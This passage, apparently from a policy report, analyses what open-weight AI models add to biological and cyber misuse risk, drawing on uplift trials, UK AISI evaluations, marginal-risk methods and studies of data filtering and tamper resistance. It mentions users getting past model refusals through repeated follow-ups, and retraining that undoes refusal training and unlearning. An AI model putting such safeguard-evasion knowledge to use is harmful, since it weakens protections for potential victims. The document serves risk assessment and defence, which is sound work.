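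On one set of virology questions, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert score. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result doesn't show that a novice with AI matches an expert who has more time or can also use AI.

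UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similar gain on a harder kind of written task. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). How much this raises the success rate depends on how often the internet-only group succeeded. If 10% of that group had succeeded, the rate with AI would be 34%, and if half had succeeded, it would be 82%.

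### Small gains in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial found much less. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them AI models as well as the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks in a real laboratory, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

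Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but with so few successes the confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

The researchers designed the trial assuming much higher success rates, about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, they estimated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A non-significant result from this trial is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

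Other measures in the trial suggest a modest benefit. On the easiest core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range makes a very large average effect unlikely.

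If the steps were independent, a 1.42-fold gain at each of three steps would multiply to an almost threefold gain over the whole sequence. The researchers estimated only a 1.32-fold gain, with a wide range, for completing the core sequence, so the trial provides no evidence that small gains compounded this way.

The easiest core task was also less of a barrier than expected, with or without AI. More than half of the internet group managed it, although the researchers had assumed that novices would struggle because people usually learn it from a mentor.

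A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is run for the US government, pointed towards a larger gain. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees without laboratory experience to carry out a common, harmless procedure that took three days. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 completed it on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time.

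AISI's unpublished work may be stronger counter-evidence. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying that, in its internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to AI. That finding alone doesn't establish uplift, because some of the novices might have succeeded without AI, as many did in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

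### What the biology trials tested, and what they left out

None of these studies reports separate results for an open-weight model. Hong and colleagues used closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so their trial is the closest to using an unrestricted open-weight model. The models that Zhang, Knight and colleagues name were also closed, but had their safeguards on. In an analysis of what participants with AI wrote, about 90% gave no sign of trouble with those safeguards, though some may have met refusals and not mentioned them.

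The participants had little help with elicitation. Everyone in Hong's trial had four hours of general training in using AI, and could use their assigned tools only during sessions. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model explain what went wrong. Participants at Los Alamos had more support, because an expert could help them write a better prompt if they got stuck. Neither laboratory study gave people specialised scaffolds or models retrained for the work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

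In the written trial, models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On one set of laboratory questions, the models alone scored 60.5% and the assisted novices scored 42.2%, so the novices were evidently not getting all the help available.

More elicitation wouldn't necessarily remove the obstacles in the laboratory. Participants in Hong's trial who used AI more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at the easiest core task. On a harder task, the models' answers often contained wrong technical details, which novices have trouble spotting. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because handling delicate samples is easier to learn by watching. An early version of the study at Los Alamos used a model with vision and speech, whose instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The researchers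 switched to a text-based reasoning model, which seemed to solve the problem, but people then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Models have also improved since these trials. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so the best open models in late 2026 are probably more capable overall than the closed models in Hong's trial. OpenAI's specially trained version of gpt-oss performed below o3, which Hong's participants could use. The trial is therefore a reasonable guide to what a novice could have done with gpt-oss in 2025, but a much weaker guide to what one could do with today's open models.

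Another gap in the evidence is how much AI helps skilled users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill in what they don't know, while specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. In the five-step example, someone with a 90% chance of completing each of four steps and a 10% chance at the fifth finishes 7% of the time. If AI raises their chance at the fifth step to 50%, they finish 33% of the time. With the same help, a novice with a 10% chance at each of the other four steps would finish only 0.005% of the time. A trial of novices could therefore find almost no effect even if the model substantially helped the people best placed to cause harm.

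A post from METR (2026), by a researcher who helped run Hong's novice trial, calls for studies of expert teams to begin now because they will be much harder to design. That trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests are still informative. It adds that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result, which it can't do for weights it has already released.

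### Why cyber is different, and where it isn't

Attacking a computer system involves fewer physical obstacles than laboratory work, and success is easy to check. A user can copy a working program for free and use an automated scaffold to start many attempts without supervising each one. The user's own skill therefore matters less than it does in a laboratory.

When a model does every step of a long operation itself, gains at each step compound, so a few more points on a test of short tasks could also make a large difference to the outcome. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of AISI's simulated network attack in one run out of ten. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a 10% success rate would require about 93% reliability at each one. Raising that reliability to 97% would lift the overall success rate to 38%.

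But when people do the work and use AI as an adviser, the measured gains in cyber are also small. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND trial for AISI that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The trial asked 157 participants to carry out three simulated attacks from start to finish, and gave a randomly chosen half of them closed AI models. Nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds, but most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant.

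Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. This kind of help could increase the number of people who attempt an attack. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, though this too could be due to chance.

Safeguards probably reduced the gains. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups to get past them. Someone using an open-weight model without refusals would not lose that time. Uplift from an equally capable open model could therefore be somewhat higher, although the trial did not test one.

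### What attackers have done with open models

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in real attacks that used AI, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were combining automated hacking tools, which security professionals had built to test defences, with "cheap, capable open models" or with access to closed models from illegal resellers.

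The tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run on a large scale. But the NCSC found they exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave typical attackers no new abilities. They were also easy to detect because they made so many attempts, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. It judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

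This account is the clearest evidence so far that capabilities in open-weight models are reaching criminals. It doesn't show how much of the rise came from open weights, because the NCSC mentions open models and resold access together, and an attacker who lost one might have switched to the other. The harm comes from speed and volume, which tests of the hardest security challenges would not measure well. A cheap model that reliably finds a forgotten password could do more damage than a more capable model that is expensive to run.

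The NCSC's advice is also only partly reassuring. Preventable attacks can still succeed because many organisations leave old weaknesses unrepaired. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, the agency's technology chief for architecture, argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers.

Records of misuse are incomplete, particularly for open weights. Because the users were on its own service, Anthropic could study 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that two-thirds of those accounts had used AI to write malicious software, and that capable attackers may choose open models to avoid such monitoring. Investigators examining an attack from the victim's side often can't tell whether AI was used. *AI Security 2026* (2026),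 by the security company Sophos, describes one case in which Sophos could prove the attacker had used AI only because the attacker had left the development tools on a device it could examine. Sophos expects the true number of AI-assisted attacks to be higher than any company can document.

### How much the absence of a catastrophe shows

People have been able to download capable models that don't refuse requests since 2023, and no publicly known attack with such a model has caused a catastrophe. This is evidence that the models of those years did not make mass harm easy, because otherwise at least one of the many people with access would probably have caused it by now. The laboratory results support the same conclusion, and METR's post reports that they led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

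Three years without a catastrophe make a very high yearly risk implausible, but they barely help to distinguish a 10% risk from a 1% one. That difference matters greatly for an attack that could kill large numbers of people. If the chance of a catastrophe were 50% a year, three years would pass without one only 13% of the time. At 10% a year, this would happen 73% of the time, and at 1% a year, 97%.

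The years without widespread catastrophic misuse are also weaker evidence about the safety of newer models, which may be capable enough to get past a step that stopped everyone before. Özcan and colleagues argued in 2025 that this record should not count as evidence of safety. That claim is slightly too strong for models that people have already used for years, but it is right about much more capable ones.

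In cyber, a report that a harm has "not yet" been seen can quickly go out of date. Martin (2026) reported on 3 November 2026, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit weaknesses more often, even though AI was helping companies find and repair them at record rates. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the marked rise and said it had begun in September. The two statements may describe slightly different things, but they suggest that officials can take weeks or months to recognise a trend that has already begun.

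On 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, and the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk. If open-weight models reach the same level within months, as they have with earlier advances, the attacks seen this autumn will be a poor guide to what those models could do.

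Ordinary cybercrime is frequent enough for investigators to notice such changes and for defenders to respond, but biological catastrophes are so rare that the first sign of a change could be a disaster. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that leading developers and government institutes now consider a major AI-enabled attack a credible concern, and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first might happen. Repeated uplift trials could give earlier warning. Hong's trial has measured how novices do without AI, which METR's post suggests would make a later gain of, say, 15 percentage points much easier to interpret.

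## How much risk does one more release add?

The marginal risk of a release depends on what people could already do without it. To estimate this risk, analysts must choose a suitable model for comparison and test both models with equal effort. A mistake in either can completely change the result. Government tests in 2026 found that each leading open-weight release was somewhat more capable at cyber tasks than the last. By November, these releases had together made freely available roughly what a leading closed model could do in June.

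### Working out what a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security for judging how much open models add to one kind of misuse. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already, such as spam filters or laws.
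4. Look for evidence that open models add to that risk.
5. Judge how easily defences could adapt to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The second and third steps can make an alarming finding look much less serious. An open-weight model may write accurate text about a dangerous virus, but that adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. It may write convincing phishing emails, but filters screen such emails whether a person or a model wrote them.

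Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of misuse. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for security flaws, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Attackers had used automated tools to find security flaws for years, the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to do so, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws. Image-editing software had long made nonconsensual sexual images possible, but open image models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then use them easily. Several incidents had already caused clear harm.

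The cyber result now looks out of date. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions look doubtful after the NCSC's warnings in autumn 2026 about AI-assisted attacks. Because the researchers stated these assumptions, readers can tell which parts of the analysis need redoing.

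Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had left out or only partly completed some of the steps. They concluded that those studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong. An incomplete analysis can't show that the added risk is low either. In 2026, Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

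Even a complete analysis doesn't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, or against what society loses if the developer keeps the model closed. It also covers only the kinds of misuse that people have already identified.

### What to compare it with

The risk added by a new open-weight model depends on whether people would otherwise use a search engine, an older open-weight model or a closed model with safeguards. In an invented example, a novice has a 30% chance of completing a harmful task with the new model, 10% with a search engine and 27% with the best existing open-weight model. A closed model would give the novice a 35% chance if it always helped, but its safeguards stop some attempts, and the novice then uses the search engine instead.

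| What the novice would otherwise use | Chance without the new model | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 10% | 20 points |
| Closed model, safeguards stop four attempts in five | 15% | 15 points |
| Best existing open-weight model | 27% | 3 points |
| Closed model, safeguards stop one attempt in five | 30% | 0 points |

Real attackers can combine these options. If the safeguards stop four attempts in five but the novice falls back on the older open-weight model, the chance without the new release is 28.6%, and the release adds only 1.4 points. The fairest comparison is therefore with the best combination a particular attacker could use. That combination varies by attacker, since someone without the hardware or skill to run the older model may have only the search engine.

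Results from comparisons with search engines have changed most since 2024. That year, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. In a more recent trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on written biology tasks. A comparison with web search alone would now make almost any capable model look dangerous, even one that added nothing beyond what available models already provide.

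How much risk an open release adds compared with closed models depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are inherently safe, because people do get past their safeguards. But ignoring safeguards that work is also a mistake. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals, which in effect assumes that attackers can always evade o3's safeguards. This understates the risk added by giving an open model to attackers whom those safeguards would have stopped. Even attackers who could evade them might prefer an open-weight model, because nobody is watching for misuse or closing accounts.

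A joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI shows how much the comparison matters. The institutes tested the model in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards turning each of 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into a working attack. The other is AISI's 32-step simulated network attack. The figures come from CAISI (2026) and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

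| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 scored eight percentage points higher on ExploitBench than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then, and completed six more steps in the network attack. It added nothing to what the closed models could already do. But the institutes had switched off the system-level safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on, so an attacker could not count on getting the 76% performance from them. How much Kimi K3 added for someone who would otherwise have used a closed model depends on how often the safeguards would have stopped them, which the evaluation did not measure.

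### Equal effort on both models

Suppose a developer works hard to bring out everything its new model can do, and the model scores 70. The developer runs an existing open-weight model with ordinary settings, and it scores 58. If the same effort would bring the existing model to 69, the release adds 1 point rather than the measured difference of 12.

Write *N(e)* for the new model's score at effort *e* and *O(e)* for the old model's, with *e₀* for light effort and *e₁* for heavy effort. Then

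*N(e₁)* − *O(e₀)* = [*N(e₁)* − *O(e₁)*] + [*O(e₁)* − *O(e₀)*]

In the example, 12 = 1 + 11. The first bracket (1) is the real difference at equal effort. The second (11) is the old model's elicitation gap, which is wrongly attributed to the new release when the two models are compared at unequal effort.

The opposite error makes a release look safer than it is. For example, a year of public work on scaffolds and fine-tuning may have raised an older model's score to 65. If a developer tests its new model quickly and gets 63, the release appears to add nothing. If the same public work later raises the new model's score to 74, the release will have added 9 points. A developer that wants to publish has little incentive to look for this error, because it can avoid finding a problem by testing its own model lightly.

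OpenAI's study of gpt-oss erred on the side of caution because Wallace and colleagues gave the worst-case training only to gpt-oss. Any lead gpt-oss had over other models was therefore probably exaggerated, and a model that still outscored it was probably more capable.

OpenAI also made a fairer comparison, between the released version of gpt-oss without browsing and the other open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models already matched gpt-oss or came close. This supports OpenAI's view that the release added little, but only at light elicitation effort. Two models that both score 58 with ordinary settings might score 69 and 75 after heavy training, and testing the released versions would not reveal that difference.

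Both models therefore need to be tested with the same level of effort, and that level needs to match the attacker's. A new model might lead the old one by 8 points with ordinary settings but by only 1 after expensive retraining, perhaps because it comes with better tools that a skilled team could have built for the old model. Its release would add a good deal of risk from casual users but very little from professionals, a difference that a single figure for marginal risk would hide.

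### Small steps add up

Each release can look acceptable compared only with the one before it, even as total risk climbs past a level nobody would have accepted at the start. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on some measure of dangerous ability, and experts have set a threshold at 65. If four developers then publish models, each 4 points better than the last, the fourth model scores 66 and crosses the threshold.

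| Release | Score | Added to the previous best | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 62 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 66 | 4 | 16 |

The fourth release passes the threshold, although it added no more than the others. A rule that allowed any release adding less than 5 points would have approved all four and would keep approving similar ones indefinitely. Comparing each model with the starting score of 50 or with the threshold would reveal the growth.

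With elicitation, an earlier release crosses the threshold. If determined users can get another 8 points out of each of these models after release, the second model reaches 66, which is above the threshold. A developer that used release-day scores would put that model at 58 and expect the next release, at 62, to stay below the threshold too.

The same increase in a score may also add different amounts of danger. Kimi K3 got only six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average in AISI's simulated attack, but it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. According to CAISI, the four publicly released models that had completed it before were all closed. A new model can therefore raise the average only modestly and still be the first open-weight model to finish an attack.

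Wallace and colleagues believed that gpt-oss added little risk, but they urged developers to consider absolute risk too, because a series of open releases could gradually reach dangerous levels without any single release being a clear leap. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether accumulated gains in ability should change their threshold for release.

A common and strong argument against refusing a release is that it achieves little when others have already published equivalent models. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that people would go on misusing the image models already in circulation even if every later model had strong safeguards. Withholding another model with the same ability would not have changed that.

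The reply is weaker when a developer only expects its rivals to publish something similar. If the fourth developer in the example withholds its model and a rival publishes an equal one two months later, the crossing is delayed by two months, which defenders could use to repair systems. The delay might also grow, because other developers couldn't build on the withheld model. And if every developer publishes because it expects someone else to publish anyway, the prediction comes true partly because they acted on it.

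OpenAI's experience shows how hard it is to tell the two situations apart. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while the company was still studying gpt-oss. Each scored about as well as gpt-oss on at least one biology test but clearly worse on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI could not have known in advance how close their scores would be to those of gpt-oss.

### How far open models trail closed ones in cyber

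The most detailed public measurements of the gap between open and closed models are in cybersecurity. In July 2026, AISI expressed this gap in months by comparing the release date of each leading open-weight model with those of closed models that had performed about equally well.

| Open-weight model | On 70 short security tasks | On simulated network attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
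| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concluded from these results that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind. It had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The result on short tasks seems fairly robust, because GLM-5.2 matched the closed models at all four levels of difficulty, from tasks for technically minded beginners to tasks that usually need more than ten years' experience. The pairings also stayed the same when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 20 times as many tokens for each.

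The open-weight models did worse on the long attacks, which are a harder test. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of a seven-month-old closed model that had not been at the frontier of cyber ability even when it was new, so its lag on these attacks was longer than the headline range. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. But unlike the short tasks, they test whether a model can sustain an intrusion from one stage to the next.

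AISI said it did no special elicitation for the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than it measured. Safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

A release can also add risk by making attacks cheaper, even if it doesn't advance the frontier. The long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open-weight models were also much cheaper on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' own prices, and someone who rents or owns the hardware would pay a different amount.

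At those prices, the $85 that pays for one long run with a Claude model would pay for 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If, to use invented success rates, the Claude model had a 10% chance of completing some attack and V4-Pro had a 1% chance, 71 attempts would give V4-Pro a 51% chance of at least one success. This advantage disappears if V4-Pro can't complete the attack, or if the target responds to the first few failures. But comparing the models on the same number of attempts can leave out much of the risk that a cheap model's release adds.

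According to Digital Today, CAISI estimated a longer lag for the same DeepSeek model, putting V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier and level with OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, whereas AISI's five-month figure came from short cyber tasks alone. A model can be further behind in some fields than in others, so neither figure should be used as an estimate of the lag in, say, biology.

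In the same evaluation, V4-Pro scored about 200 points above Kimi K2.5, previously the highest-scoring Chinese model. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point gain roughly triples the odds of solving a task, raising a 50% chance to about 75%, or a 5% chance to about 14%. That is a large step for one release, but others have been small. NIST described Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in cyber and mathematics, even though it was the most capable Chinese model at the time.

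The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3 was so far behind in cyber because Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, as Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, had accused the company of doing. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for attack techniques, so those outputs would contain few examples of such techniques. If this explanation is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open ones. The explanation is still speculative, and it depends on the accusation being true.

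In July, AISI cautioned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large gains that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. Moonshot's next model largely resolved that uncertainty. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as good at simulated network attacks as a model that was at the frontier of closed models in June.

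*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version that began outside the network, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did. Neither model broke into a third network, which had no known weaknesses, in 12 attempts each. With so few attempts, one model could still be moderately better than the other. The tests also had no active defenders and did not cover exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been furthest behind.

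Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing when AISI ran it as released, but AISI had to disable safeguards on the closed model, Mythos 5. As with Kimi K3, equal scores therefore understate what the release added for people who could use only the safeguarded public version of the closed model.

Each successful Kimi run cost about $42, but an attacker would also have to pay for the failed runs. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each success would cost about $140 if three runs in ten succeed, and about $420 if one in ten does.

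Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI judged that the lag had broadly held since July. Risk can still grow quickly when the lag is steady. If closed models have ability *C(t)* at time *t* and open models are always *L* months behind, open models have ability *C(t − L)*, which rises just as quickly. As open models improve, anyone can use them, without safeguards, to attempt more serious attacks.

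According to Faisal, AISI thinks open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models during 2027. Those closed models include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models, which broke into the third network in every run they completed.

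## Can developers make dangerous capabilities harder to bring out?

A developer that expects its next open-weight model to have dangerous capabilities can try to weaken them before it publishes the weights. Refusal training offers little protection, because users can easily undo it. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better. It has made biological knowledge much harder to restore in small models, but results from large models are weaker. Hacking may be too closely tied to ordinary programming for the same approach to work well.

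### Hiding an ability or never teaching it

Refusal training hides an ability but leaves it in place. *Unlearning* methods go further by changing a finished model so that it no longer seems to know a subject, but much of the knowledge usually stays in the weights. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from earlier research that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it.

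The alternative is *data filtering*, in which the developer removes dangerous material from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. This should be harder to undo than hiding an ability the model already has. A user can recover a hidden ability by reversing a fairly small change, using examples that contain none of the dangerous knowledge. If the data was filtered, the user has to supply a lot of that knowledge and know enough to tell good material from bad.

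In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this difference by retraining protected models on text unrelated to biology. The unlearning methods quickly stopped working, so the knowledge they were meant to erase must still have been in the weights. Models trained on filtered data gained none of that knowledge from the retraining.

Tamper resistance is best understood as a cost. Casper and colleagues point out that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make the work more burdensome. The useful measure is how much more data, computing and skill a user needs than they would with an unprotected model. Attackers can also switch models, so the barrier they face is only

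min(cost of restoring the ability, cost of the best alternative)

Even if restoring an ability removed by a filter cost $50,000, an attacker would pay nothing if an equally capable model without the filter were free to download, or if anyone had published a copy with the ability restored.

### Filtering biology out of a small model

O'Brien and colleagues, from UK AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on the full data and others on versions without material related to biological threats.

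The filter first searched every document for a list of technical terms and kept those that contained too few to raise concern. The strictest version removed all the rest, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A gentler version used a small AI classifier to keep harmless documents in the final stage, so it removed only about 5% there. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

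To measure what the models knew, the team used the biology part of the harmless question set that also appears in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, nearly twice what random guessing would. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model judged each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. (Some of the biology accuracy in the *Toolkit*'s results may likewise come from skill at multiple-choice tests.)

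The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by retraining them for 10,000 steps, each a small update to the weights, on 305 million tokens of scientific text. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best defences that developers add after pretraining. The protection wasn't complete, as a different kind of attack was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions, though not when the model judged each answer separately.

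The team's tests showed no loss of unrelated knowledge, reading comprehension or common sense. But the filters also removed a lot of harmless science, which O'Brien and colleagues warn may affect the models in ways that standard tests don't cover.

The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when they could read a passage containing the answer. Adding an unlearning method blocked this, but no defence in the study withstood a combination of attacks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a research review, notes that search tools limit what any training-time defence can guarantee.

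How much this gap matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model may add little, because a person who can search for a document can also read it. That seems too optimistic for a novice, who may need someone to explain the document. Casper and colleagues make a better case for filtering. They argue that human experts are better than non-experts at finding answers online, so a model that knows nothing about a subject may also be bad at searching for information on it. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

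O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false information about biological threats, hoping to make the real knowledge even harder to restore. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and filtered models often scored higher after training on the false documents. They suspect that even incorrect text about biology helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. In other studies, models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude or compliant without precise knowledge, whereas technical facts come from a small share of the training documents, which a filter can remove.

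### Computing is cheap, but good data may not be

The 10,000 steps of retraining that the model withstood took about 17 hours on two high-end Nvidia processors, or 34 processor-hours. At $3 per processor-hour, that costs about $100. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run several thousand more, so computing alone is a weak barrier for a model of this size.

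O'Brien and colleagues place more hope in the cost of data as an obstacle to attackers. The creators of the question set and its accompanying documents reported spending over $200,000 on them, from which O'Brien and colleagues infer that collecting good retraining material could require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than the fairly harmless documents in their study.

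If data is the barrier, filtering protects best against people with money and machine-learning skill but no scientific training. Specialists could build a better data set, but they need the model's help less. The worry is that a specialist will restore the filtered capabilities and share the model.

The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how data quality affects the results of retraining. A mediocre $5,000 dataset might work nearly as well as an excellent $100,000 one. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the filtering study, reach a more cautious conclusion than that study does. They say it's unclear whether developers can make models resistant enough to meaningfully hinder misuse.

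The history of tamper-resistant training, which leaves the pretraining data alone and trains a finished model to withstand later changes, is another reason for caution. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues described their method as the first to prove robust under rigorous testing. Later that year, Qi and colleagues found that such protection was less durable than first reported. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers often report that their own defences survive thousands of examples or more, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps. The 10,000-step result for filtering came from the team that built the filter, so it also needs outside testing.

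### Removing words instead of documents

Discarding whole documents loses useful material, but keeping them leaves dangerous passages in. Rathi and Radford tried removing individual tokens instead. They aimed to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology, a closely related field. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too small to show real dangerous abilities.

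They measured the effect as a *compute slowdown*, which is the compute-equivalent gain of Davidson and colleagues in reverse:

compute slowdown = compute used with filtered data / compute needed with unfiltered data for the same result

The table gives results for the largest models. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. The last column shows how much retraining the filtered model needed to match an unfiltered model on medical text, relative to the amount needed by a model protected by a leading unlearning method.

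| Protection | Compute slowdown in medicine | Retraining needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Not applicable | 1 |
| Removing documents | About 30 | 1.5 |
| Removing tokens | Over 7,000 | 13 |

The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how little medicine the model learned from the filtered data, not the effort needed to undo the filter. Undoing it is easier because someone who restores the ability trains on unfiltered medical text and starts from a model that already knows language and biology. Removing tokens slowed learning more than 200 times as much as removing documents did, but restoring the ability took only about nine times as much training as it did after removing documents.

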